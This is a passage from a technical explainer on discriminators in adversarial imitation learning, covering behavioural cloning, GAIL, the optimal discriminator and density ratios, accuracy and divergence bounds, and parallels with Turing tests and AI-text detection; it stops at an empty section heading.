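# Discriminators in adversarial imitation learning as classifiers of human and artificial behaviour

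## How imitation learning came to contain a classifier

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent (the learner) acquires a skill from recordings of another agent (the demonstrator) using it. It suits tasks such as driving, where people can easily demonstrate good behaviour but struggle to write a formula that scores it. Adversarial imitation learning, a family of these methods that dates from 2016, trains two neural networks together. One network controls the learner. The other, the discriminator, is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample of behaviour came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. When the demonstrator is a person, the discriminator looks like an automatic test of whether behaviour is human.

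Researchers usually call the demonstrator the expert. Early definitions of the field covered only human experts, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) recount in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. Today the expert may be any agent that is good at the task, and in much of the research it is another program.

In the standard description of an agent in an environment, the environment is in some state at each step, for instance the position and speed of a car and the shape of the road ahead. The agent takes an action, such as turning the wheel, which helps to determine the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, in each state. A trajectory is one run of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. An imitation learner typically receives a set of the expert's trajectories but no score for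 its own performance.

### Copying one action at a time

The oldest approach, behavioural cloning, dates back to the late 1980s and systems such as ALVINN, which mapped camera images directly to driving commands. It splits the expert's trajectories into state-action pairs and uses them for supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, training typically reduces the squared distance between the network's output and the expert's action. If the action is a choice among buttons, training raises the probability that the network assigns to the button the expert pressed. The learner does not have to act in the environment during training.

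Errors can compound in imitation learning because the learner's own actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, over a task of T steps. If every mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake can carry the learner into states that appear nowhere in the demonstrations, where it may err at every remaining step. This can begin at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can lead to up to T mistakes, which gives a bound of T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per run, while the bound allows 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this growth with the square of T does occur on some problems.

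Ross and colleagues also showed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart round a track that floats in space. The cloned controller kept falling off, and more laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone would get stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get out. The researchers proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training.

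More recent theory improves the outlook for discrete actions but worsens it for continuous ones. When actions are discrete, as with words or chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, and a suitable training loss can sometimes remove the growth altogether. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system it controls naturally damps disturbances. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert. The paper's simulations suggest that more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking"), can avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential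 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking together with changes to how the expert's data are collected. Adversarial imitation instead lets the learner practise in the environment.

### Where the classifier came from

Reinforcement learning, the standard method of learning by trial and error, adjusts a policy to collect more reward, but an imitator has no reward to collect. One solution, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the demonstrations to find a cost function (a scoring rule) under which the expert does better than any other policy, then trains the learner on that function. Because the cost function applies to whole trajectories, compounding errors are not an issue. However, the search is very slow because many versions run a round of reinforcement learning for every candidate cost function.

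Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what this two-stage procedure amounts to. It finds a policy whose occupancy measure lies close to the expert's. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1. So the learner could skip the cost function and match the expert's occupancy measure directly. But a finite set of recordings misses most of the possible state-action pairs, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly would never visit them. The learner therefore needs a softer measure of the distance between two distributions that it knows only through samples.

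A classifier trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's can measure the distance between their distributions. The better the best possible classifier performs, the further apart the distributions are. Ho and Ermon showed that, for one particular penalty on the cost function, the distance in their formula equals the best log-likelihood score that any such classifier can achieve. The classifier thus came into imitation learning as a way to measure the gap between distributions, and the derivation does not refer to people.

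The same arrangement already existed for images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator turns random noise into samples such as pictures of handwritten digits, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is a real picture from the data. D is trained to maximise the average of ln D over real samples plus the average of ln(1 − D) over generated ones, and the generator is trained to minimise the same quantity. The two are trained in turn, with one update each in the original experiments. In the ideal case, the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the data, and D equals 1/2 everywhere. Ho and Ermon replaced the generated pictures with the learner's state-action pairs and the real pictures with the expert's, and called the result generative adversarial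 imitation learning, or GAIL.

### One cycle of GAIL

Training starts with a fixed file of expert state-action pairs and two randomly initialized networks, a policy and a discriminator. The current policy first runs in the environment for several thousand steps, and the program stores each state it reached and action it took. The program labels these pairs "learner" and the pairs in the file "expert", then updates the discriminator once to raise its output on expert pairs and lower it on learner pairs.

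The program then passes the learner's pairs through the updated discriminator and converts each output into a reward that rises with the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. GAIL's formula, −ln(1 − D), gives a reward of 0.36 for an output of 0.3 and 1.20 for an output of 0.7. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if they lead to more reward, immediately or later in the run. In a GAN, the discriminator's error signal can pass directly back into the generator. Here, the states the policy reaches also depend on an environment with unknown dynamics, so the program has to find out by trial which actions lead to more reward. Ho and Ermon used the TRPO algorithm, which limits how much the policy can change in one step. The cycle then repeats with new behaviour from the updated policy.

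*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a textbook (Santana, 2025), illustrates the alternating updates of learner and discriminator with invented scores for whole trajectories. The discriminator first gives the expert 0.9 and the learner 0.3. After a policy update, the learner's new behaviour scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on that behaviour, and the same trajectory drops to 0.5. The learner's behaviour did not change between the last two scores, so a score has meaning only relative to the discriminator that gave it.

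In the original 2016 paper, a high output from D means "learner", whereas in most current implementations, as Santana notes, it means "expert". When reading the paper or old code, it helps to check which convention is used, because mixing the two would reward the learner for being recognisable as the learner.

GAIL addresses compounding error by training the learner in the states that its own mistakes produce. A step that leads somewhere the expert never went tends to lower the rewards that follow, so training pushes the policy to avoid the step or recover from it. The method does not need to query an expert during training, but it requires a great deal of interaction with the environment.

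### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic tasks that involved balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from a reaching arm to a walking humanoid with 376 numbers in each observation. They compared the method with behavioural cloning and two older forms of apprenticeship learning, feature expectation matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, both of which restrict the cost function to combinations of features fixed in advance. The policies and the discriminator all had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

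These are the average scores with the smallest set of demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tried on each task. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 19 | 200 | 72 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 1 | −200 | −75 | −131 | −77 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | −200 | −99 | −137 | −102 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
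| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | −67 |

On the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On Reacher, an arm-control task, behavioural cloning made better use of the data, and plain GAIL did worse than random actions when given four demonstrations. GAIL needed little expert data but a lot of practice. For the humanoid, 80 trajectories of about 50 steps each provided about 4,000 expert state-action pairs, while the learner generated 75 million pairs of its own.

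Ho and Ermon trained every expert policy in these experiments by reinforcement learning on the task's true cost. The discriminator therefore separated one program from another, and its output did not indicate whether anything was human. The table also measures success at the task rather than resemblance to the expert. On HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, the GAIL policy averaged 4,840 with a standard deviation of 95, while its expert averaged 4,463 with a standard deviation of 106. The learner outscored the expert by enough that one could distinguish most of its runs from the expert's by total score alone.

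A discriminator classifies human against artificial behaviour only when people supplied the demonstrations, and human demonstrations pose a different problem from artificial ones. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and compared human with program-generated demonstrations on two tasks for a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The human operators sometimes sat idle before acting, perhaps to think, chose different actions in the same state, and may have based their actions on more than the current state. They could also end a demonstration when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to run for exactly 200 steps. A classifier could use this difference in length without learning anything about how people move. Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations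 are a poor proxy for human ones, but cautioned that two tasks are too few to be conclusive.

### The resemblance to Turing's game

When the demonstrations come from humans, the set-up resembles the imitation game in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In that game, an interrogator questions a hidden man and a hidden woman, reads their typed answers, and has to say which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes this game from a 1948 version based on chess and a 1952 version with a single contestant, who is either a computer or a human. GAIL partly resembles both the 1948 and 1952 versions, because its samples are actions in a situation, like moves in a game, and its discriminator scores each one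 separately.

The differences between the discriminator and Turing's judge matter more than the similarities to anyone who wants to rely on the verdict. Turing's judge draws on a lifetime of experience with people, while the discriminator is a network whose only information about the expert comes from the demonstrations. The judge can also follow up a suspicious answer with a harder question, but the discriminator usually has to classify whatever behaviour it is given. Because the discriminator changes as the imitator does, an imitator that scores well has met the latest version of a changing standard.

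A discriminator can be used to train a policy or to judge its realism. A training discriminator supplies the learner's reward, and it works well if the policy improves. A realism judge measures how far the learner's behaviour can still be told from the expert's, and it works well if it finds the differences that exist. These aims can conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a discriminator which rejects poor early samples with high confidence may leave the generator almost no gradient to learn from. Orsini and colleagues likewise note that an overly accurate discriminator can make the agent's training harder. This is one reason practitioners commonly regularise the discriminator, limiting how closely it can fit its data. Regularisation may help a policy to learn, but it could also prevent a realism judge from detecting the differences it was built to find.

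## What the discriminator's output measures

Training discriminators and realism judges usually learn from the same objective as the discriminator in a GAN, known as binary cross-entropy. For state-action pairs, the quantity to maximise is

J(D) = average of ln D(s, a) over expert pairs + average of ln(1 − D(s, a)) over learner pairs

Both terms are at most zero. On an expert pair, an output of 0.9 contributes −0.11, an output of 0.5 contributes −0.69 and an output of 0.1 contributes −2.30, so a confident mistake lowers the total far more than an uncertain output does. With unlimited data and no restriction on its output at any pair, a discriminator would settle on one particular output for each pair.

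### The optimal discriminator

Let ρ_E and ρ_π be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ, which makes its values add up to 1 and turns it into a probability distribution over state-action pairs. The two averages then become one sum over all pairs:

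J(D) = Σ [ρ_E(s, a) ln D(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) ln(1 − D(s, a))]

The value of D at one pair places no limit on its value at another, so maximising the sum means maximising each term on its own. Write a for ρ_E and b for ρ_π at some pair. The slope of a ln D + b ln(1 − D) is a/D − b/(1 − D). It is positive when D is small, negative when D is large, and zero where a(1 − D) = bD. Solving for D gives the optimal discriminator:

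D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument for generated images. The formula leaves D* undefined at pairs that neither agent visits, so a network's output there depends only on how it extrapolates.

Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016) derived the same result from Bayes' rule in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Half of the training pairs come from the expert, so the prior probability that a pair came from the expert is 1/2. A given pair occurs in the expert's data at rate ρ_E and in the learner's at rate ρ_π, so the expert accounts for a share ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) of its appearances. This makes D* an actual probability, but only for a pair drawn at random from that even mixture. Baram and colleagues keep the reversed labels of the original GAIL paper.

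Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the denominator and leaves ρ_E/ρ_π, which researchers call the density ratio. The logit of the optimal discriminator is the logarithm of this ratio:

ln(D*/(1 − D*)) = ln(ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a))

A logit of 0 means both agents visit the pair equally often. A logit of 1.10, or D = 0.75, means the expert visits it three times as often as the learner. When Chirra and colleagues trained learners on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, many of the estimated logits for the learner's own pairs lay between −1 and 0 (D between 0.27 and 0.5), with a tail reaching to about −2 (D = 0.12). Negative values are expected, because a learner spends more of its time on the pairs it overuses relative to the expert.

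Estimating the ratio is easier than estimating the two distributions separately. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that one can calculate the ratio from the distributions but not the distributions from the ratio. D* therefore doesn't indicate how typical a behaviour is. A bizarre manoeuvre that both agents make once in a million steps gets an output of 0.5, as does an everyday action that both perform equally often.

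### Choosing actions and reaching states

How often an agent visits a state-action pair depends on how often it reaches the state and on how often it then chooses the action. The density ratio splits in the same way, and its logarithm is a sum:

ln(ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a)) = ln(π_E(a | s)/π(a | s)) + ln(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

Here π_E and π are the policies of the expert and the learner, and ρ(s) is the share of time an agent spends in state s. Baram and colleagues call the two ratios φ(s, a) and ψ(s). They reverse the labels, so their discriminator's output, 1/(1 + φψ), is the probability of the learner, and the probability of the expert is φψ/(1 + φψ). *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) derives the same sum with the learner in the numerator, and uses a second discriminator to help separate the terms.

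The output can depend mainly on how often the expert and the learner reach a state, rather than on what they do there. Suppose the expert takes a wrong motorway exit in 2% of its runs and the learner in 8%, and both drive identically afterwards. At every step after the exit, D* is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2, whatever the agent does. An engineer who read these outputs as scores for individual actions would conclude that the learner drives badly on side roads, when its only fault is taking the wrong exit more often than the expert.

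The two parts can also cancel. At a junction, the expert might turn left 70% of the time and the learner 50%, while the learner reaches the junction 1.4 times as often as the expert. Left turns there are then equally common in both datasets, so D* is exactly 0.5 for a left turn even though the agents differ in both respects. The difference does show in the output for a right turn, which is 0.3.

An optimal output of 0.5 at every state-action pair is much stronger evidence than 0.5 at one pair, because it requires the learner and expert to have identical occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so the learner must also have the expert's policy. The theorem covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, not behaviour that depends on memory.

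### What the loss and the accuracy measure

The outputs at individual pairs combine into two summary figures, the loss and the accuracy, and each corresponds to a standard distance between distributions. Putting D* back into the objective gives the best score that any discriminator can reach:

J(D*) = −ln 4 + 2 · JSD(ρ_E, ρ_π)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions is the mean of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from M, the average of the two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution ρ from M is the average of ln(ρ/M) over samples from ρ. The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, when they have nothing in common. Ho and Ermon use the sum of the two divergences instead of the mean, so their figure is twice as large.

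Machine-learning software normally reports the average loss per sample, which is −J/2 on balanced data. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every sample has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The lowest possible loss is ln 2 − JSD, so the JSD is the most a discriminator can improve on 0.693. Other objectives and rewards lead to other divergences.

Accuracy corresponds to total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

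TV = ½ Σ |ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)|

The most accurate classifier assigns each pair to whichever agent visits it more often. On balanced data it is right in a share ½ max(ρ_E, ρ_π) of all cases at that pair, and adding these shares over all pairs gives

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) already called this result folklore. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) applies it to detecting AI-written text and stresses that the remaining error comes from the overlap between the two sources. If a text could have come from either source, a better algorithm cannot recover its origin from the text alone. Perfect accuracy requires that the two sources have no possible outputs in common.

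### One turn at a junction

In another version of the junction example, both agents spend the same share of their time at the junction, so only the choice of action matters. The expert turns left 70% of the time and the learner 50%.

For a left turn, D* is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583, and the logit is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336. For a right turn, D* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375, and the logit is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511. The best classifier labels left turns "expert" and right turns "learner". It is correct for 70% of the expert's turns and 50% of the learner's, an average of 60%. The distance formula gives the same accuracy, since TV is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 and 1/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.6.

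The loss looks even less impressive. With a JSD of 0.021, the lowest possible loss is 0.672, compared with 0.693 for a discriminator that has learned nothing, so someone reading a training chart could easily mistake this optimal discriminator for a failed one.

### Twenty-five turns

Suppose the classifier receives 25 independent turns, along with the information that one agent made them all. The probability of the series is the product of the individual turns' probabilities, so the density ratios multiply and the logits add. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney, 2026) gives the general rule for two-valued signals. Here, each left turn adds 0.336 to the total and each right turn subtracts 0.511. The verdict is "expert" if the total is positive, which requires at least 16 left turns.

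A simpler rule takes a verdict on each turn and lets the majority decide, which requires only 13 left turns. The binomial distribution gives the accuracy of both rules:

| Rule | Left turns needed for "expert" | Expert runs identified | Learner runs identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the logits | 16 of 25 | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 13 of 25 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

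More turns make the expert and the learner easier to tell apart because the expected difference between their counts grows faster than the chance variation. Over 25 turns, the expert averages 17.5 left turns and the learner 12.5. This gap of five is about twice the standard deviation of either count, whereas the gap for a single turn is less than half the standard deviation. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, as long as the sources differ at all. Here the distance rises from 0.2 for one turn to about 0.70 for 25. Adding the logits over 101 turns identifies the agent correctly about 98% of the time.

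The vote loses information because it uses only the sign of each logit and ignores its size. A right turn is about one and a half times as informative as a left turn, but both count as one vote. For example, the vote attributes a run of 14 left turns and 11 right turns to the expert, but the logits add up to −0.91, which gives a probability of only 0.29 that the run is the expert's. The vote never exceeds 75% accuracy, however long the runs are, because the learner turns left half the time and so gets a majority of left turns in half of its runs.

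Nagananda and colleagues prove that a majority vote is optimal under certain conditions of symmetry, including equally reliable voters who err equally often in either direction. These conditions would hold at the junction if the learner turned left 30% of the time, since the two logits would then be equal in size. Weighting the votes by reliability is not enough to fix the original example, because the weight has to depend on what the agent did. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses the classic rule, in which each voter's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. All 25 single-turn verdicts are 60% accurate, so this rule would weight them equally and give the plain majority vote again.

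Voting can lose much more accuracy than this. Suppose that the expert pauses at 20% of steps and the learner never pauses. The best accuracy from one step is again 60%. But a single pause identifies the expert, and 99.6% of the expert's 25-step runs contain at least one, so adding the logits gives an accuracy of about 99.8%. A majority vote stays at about 50%, because the expert almost never pauses at more than half the steps in a run. Two discriminators with the same single-step accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how accurately they can classify whole runs. The discriminator's loss does distinguish these cases, since the JSD is 0.075 for the pauses and 0.021 for the turns.

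Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. As the pauses show, rare but conclusive actions can make detection much quicker. A tester may also be able to choose what to observe. Schnell describes an interrogator who uses earlier answers to choose each new question, looking for questions that best separate the two sources. The equivalent for behaviour is to start the agent in situations where its choices would differ most from the expert's, such as the junction, instead of waiting for them to arise.

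### Adding logits along a real trajectory

The steps of a real trajectory are rarely independent. If each agent chose a direction at the start and turned that way all 25 times, the last 24 turns would add no information and the best accuracy would stay at 60%. Yet adding the logits of 25 left turns would give 8.4, or a probability of 0.9998 that the expert made them, when the correct probability is 0.583.

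A subtler problem arises even when both policies depend only on the current state. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the agent chooses its action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. Both agents act in the same environment, so everything except the choices of action cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

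ln(P_E(trajectory)/P_π(trajectory)) = Σₜ ln(π_E(aₜ | sₜ)/π(aₜ | sₜ))

The correct total for a run therefore includes only the action part of each logit, because the earlier actions already account for how the agent reached each state. A standard discriminator's logit also includes the state part, so adding its outputs along a run counts some evidence more than once.

In the motorway example, a run that leaves by the wrong exit has a probability of 0.2 of being the expert's. That probability should not change afterwards, since both agents drive identically from there. But the discriminator's logit is −1.39 at every later step, and over 50 steps these logits sum to about −69, which implies near certainty that the learner was driving. A classifier trained on whole trajectories avoids this error, as does one that isolates the action part.

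### One learner and one mix of data

D* depends on the learner's occupancy measure, so its output for the same expert action changes when the learner changes. If the expert turns left at the junction 70% of the time, a left turn scores 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 against a learner that turns left half the time. Against a learner that turns left 90% of the time, it scores 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44, and D* classifies left turns as the learner's. Neither score measures how characteristic left turns are of the expert or of people in general.

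In many systems, the "learner" class includes behaviour from earlier versions of the learner. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, reduced the practice that adversarial imitation needs by an average factor of 10, partly by training the discriminator on a replay buffer, a store of behaviour from earlier in training. As they note, the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies that the learner has had. Suppose that half of the buffer comes from an early policy that turned left 10% of the time and half from the current one, which turns left 70% of the time, as the expert does. The mixture turns left 40% of the time, so D* for a left turn is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.64, even though the current learner matches the expert. Reweighting the old samples would correct this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate. Kostrikov and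 colleagues left them out and found that the learner still trained well, but a discriminator trained this way would give wrong answers if used to judge the realism of the current learner's behaviour.

The discriminator's output also depends on the proportions of the two classes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* shows that the optimal logit is the log density ratio plus the log ratio of the class frequencies. With one expert pair for every three learner pairs, every logit shifts by ln(1/3) = −1.10. Perfectly matched behaviour then gets an output of 0.25, and the output for a left turn at the junction falls from 0.583 to 0.32. Using equal numbers of expert and learner pairs removes the shift, as does averaging the loss over each class separately.

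A discriminator trained on an even mix also needs correcting if it is used where one class is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and passes 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right. If only 1% are, then among 10,000 essays the same detector flags 95 of the 100 AI-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right.

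There is also no single distribution of human behaviour for ρ_E to represent. Schnell makes this point about prose, which varies with the writer's subject, education and native language, and describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT had enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. Other researchers built detectors for one standardised examination, and these classified essays from it almost perfectly, with no sign of this bias. A discriminator trained on five careful drivers likewise learns to recognise those five drivers' behaviour, and it may classify a sixth person's driving as the machine's.

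### Source, skill and intention

The formula for D* contains only frequencies, with no term for success at the task. If the expert turns left at the junction more often than the learner does, a left turn gets the higher output even if turning right is the better choice. An agent can be easy to identify because it performs better than its expert, as with the HalfCheetah policy that outscored the program it imitated. The output also doesn't show why an agent acted. A driver who slows down to let someone cross and a program that slows down because of a faulty sensor may produce identical state-action pairs, to which the optimal discriminator must give the same output.

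Schnell separates several claims that people tend to conflate when they read a detector's score: that a text resembles the output of a class of sources, that it comes from that class, that a particular person used an AI to write it, and that this person broke a rule by doing so. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. A discriminator's output bears on the first two, within the mixture it was trained on.

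### When the network falls short of the optimum

The discussion so far concerns D*, which no one has in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity that reaches its optimum after each change to the generator. Their algorithm does not train the discriminator to completion, because that would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. What a real discriminator learns depends on its architecture, its regularisation, the available samples and the number of updates since the learner last changed.

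An output near 0.5 is ambiguous. The optimal discriminator would output 0.5 if the learner matched the expert, but a network that had barely trained, or that could not represent the difference between learner and expert, might also give an output near 0.5.

High accuracy is easier to interpret than low accuracy. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that, for any classifier on balanced data, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. If a discriminator's expected accuracy on new samples is 60%, the distance is at least 0.2, even if the network is crude. At 50% accuracy the lower bound is zero, which holds for any two agents. The samples must be new because a network can memorise its training pairs and separate them perfectly even when the two agents behave identically.

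The usual cutoff of 0.5 can also obscure a difference that is present in the discriminator's outputs. If an imperfect discriminator gives left turns at the junction 0.45 and right turns 0.30, a cutoff of 0.5 classifies every turn as the learner's and is right 50% of the time. A cutoff of 0.4 is right 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy for a single turn. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) describes a method that uses other cutoffs. At each cutoff, the accuracy on expert samples is added to the accuracy on learner samples, and 1 is subtracted. The largest result, after an adjustment for sampling error, is still a valid lower bound on the distance. In this example, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, which is the whole difference between the agents, even though all the discriminator's outputs are below 0.5.

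## Choosing the discriminator's inputs and architecture

A discriminator can classify single states, state-action pairs, video clips or whole runs, and the formula for the optimal output has the same form in each case. The choice of input limits how accurate the discriminator can be. Removing part of each sample, or summarising the sample, can reduce the total variation distance between two agents but never increase it, so extra input never lowers the best possible accuracy. However, the discriminator needs more data to learn from extra input, and it can identify the source from details unrelated to behaviour, such as the background of a video. The architecture determines which of the available differences the network can learn to use.

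### States, actions and transitions

GAIL's state-action pairs are enough in principle if both agents choose their actions from the current state alone. But recordings of people often lack the actions. A film of someone walking shows where the limbs are, but not the forces the muscles apply.

Comparing states alone, without actions, hides the order of events. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and Weinberger, 2023) describes a task in which the agent should run clockwise round a circle. A learner that runs anticlockwise passes through the same positions equally often, so a discriminator that receives only positions stays at chance accuracy. Adding velocity to the state would distinguish the two directions.

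Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, gave the discriminator two consecutive states instead. Their method, GAIfO, replaces the occupancy measure with the discounted frequency of each transition from a state s to a next state s′:

ρ(s, s′) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Because the formula sums over actions, it cannot distinguish between actions that produce the same next state. In a video game, one player might keep pressing "forward" against a wall while another lets go of the key, and the character stands still in both cases. Torabi and colleagues accept this limitation because they want the learner to have the same effect on its environment as the expert, whatever actions it takes. In their simulated control tasks, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions. But someone who wants to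 know whether a person was playing may need the key presses.

Transitions can also give the discriminator too much information. *AMP* (2021) describes a method for training simulated characters on clips of human movement, and notes that a character's body may be physically unable to reproduce a human actor's transitions exactly. The discriminator still provided a useful reward for a wide range of movements. But if it were used to classify behaviour as human or artificial, it might achieve high accuracy from a difference between the two bodies that no policy could remove.

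### Behaviour that depends on the past

Suppose an agent passes through a series of identical junctions. The expert alternates between left and right, while the learner flips a fair coin. Both turn left half the time, so D* is 0.5 for either turn and a single-step discriminator can't do better than chance. Collecting more turns doesn't help if the discriminator scores them one at a time, because every logit is zero and so is their sum.

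Suppose the discriminator receives two consecutive turns. The expert produces left-right half the time and right-left the other half. The learner produces all four combinations a quarter of the time each. The total variation distance is ½(¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = ½, so the best accuracy is 75%. D* is 0 for two turns in the same direction, which only the learner makes, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 for an alternating pair. The discriminator still misclassifies the learner's pairs that alternate by chance. Over k consecutive turns, the learner alternates throughout with probability (½)ᵏ⁻¹, so the best accuracy is 1 − (½)ᵏ, or 97% for five turns and 99.9% for ten.

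The state could instead record the previous turn. A single state-action pair would then show whether the agent had alternated, and the best accuracy would again be 75%. The learner's policy would also need that record, because a policy that receives only the current junction cannot learn to alternate, however good its discriminator is.

The length of the input matters because people rarely act on the present moment alone. A player who remembers searching a room doesn't search it again, and a driver changes lane for an exit that is still out of sight. Suppose a person pauses for ten consecutive steps in every hundred, while a program pauses at random on 10% of steps. A discriminator that sees a single step can't tell them apart. With two consecutive steps, it can use the fact that the program switches between pausing and moving more often, but its accuracy can't exceed 58%. A window of a hundred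 steps would separate the two almost perfectly, since the program would almost never take all its pauses in one block. Recognising a plan may require an even longer window. If a player picks up a key for a door that is ten minutes away, the input has to include both events to show that the detour had a purpose.

Whole trajectories contain all these patterns, but they are hard to learn from. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a whole-trajectory discriminator with 50 demonstrations per task. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the resulting policy scored 461, while a closely related single-step method scored 1,239 and the expert 1,538. The researchers found that the whole-trajectory discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. Fifty demonstrations provide only 50 expert samples if each sample is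 a whole trajectory, but many thousands if each is a single step. Classifying a whole trajectory also doesn't identify which of its actions were at fault.

A discriminator can also receive context that it does not judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models to imitate particular users of chatbots and Reddit. A second language model, the judge, receives the user's history and scores how hard it would be to tell the imitation from the user's own reply. The history allows the judge to mark down a reply that someone could have written but this user probably would not. Both human and automated evaluators rated simulators trained on this score above those trained to match the user's actual reply.

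### Images and camera angles

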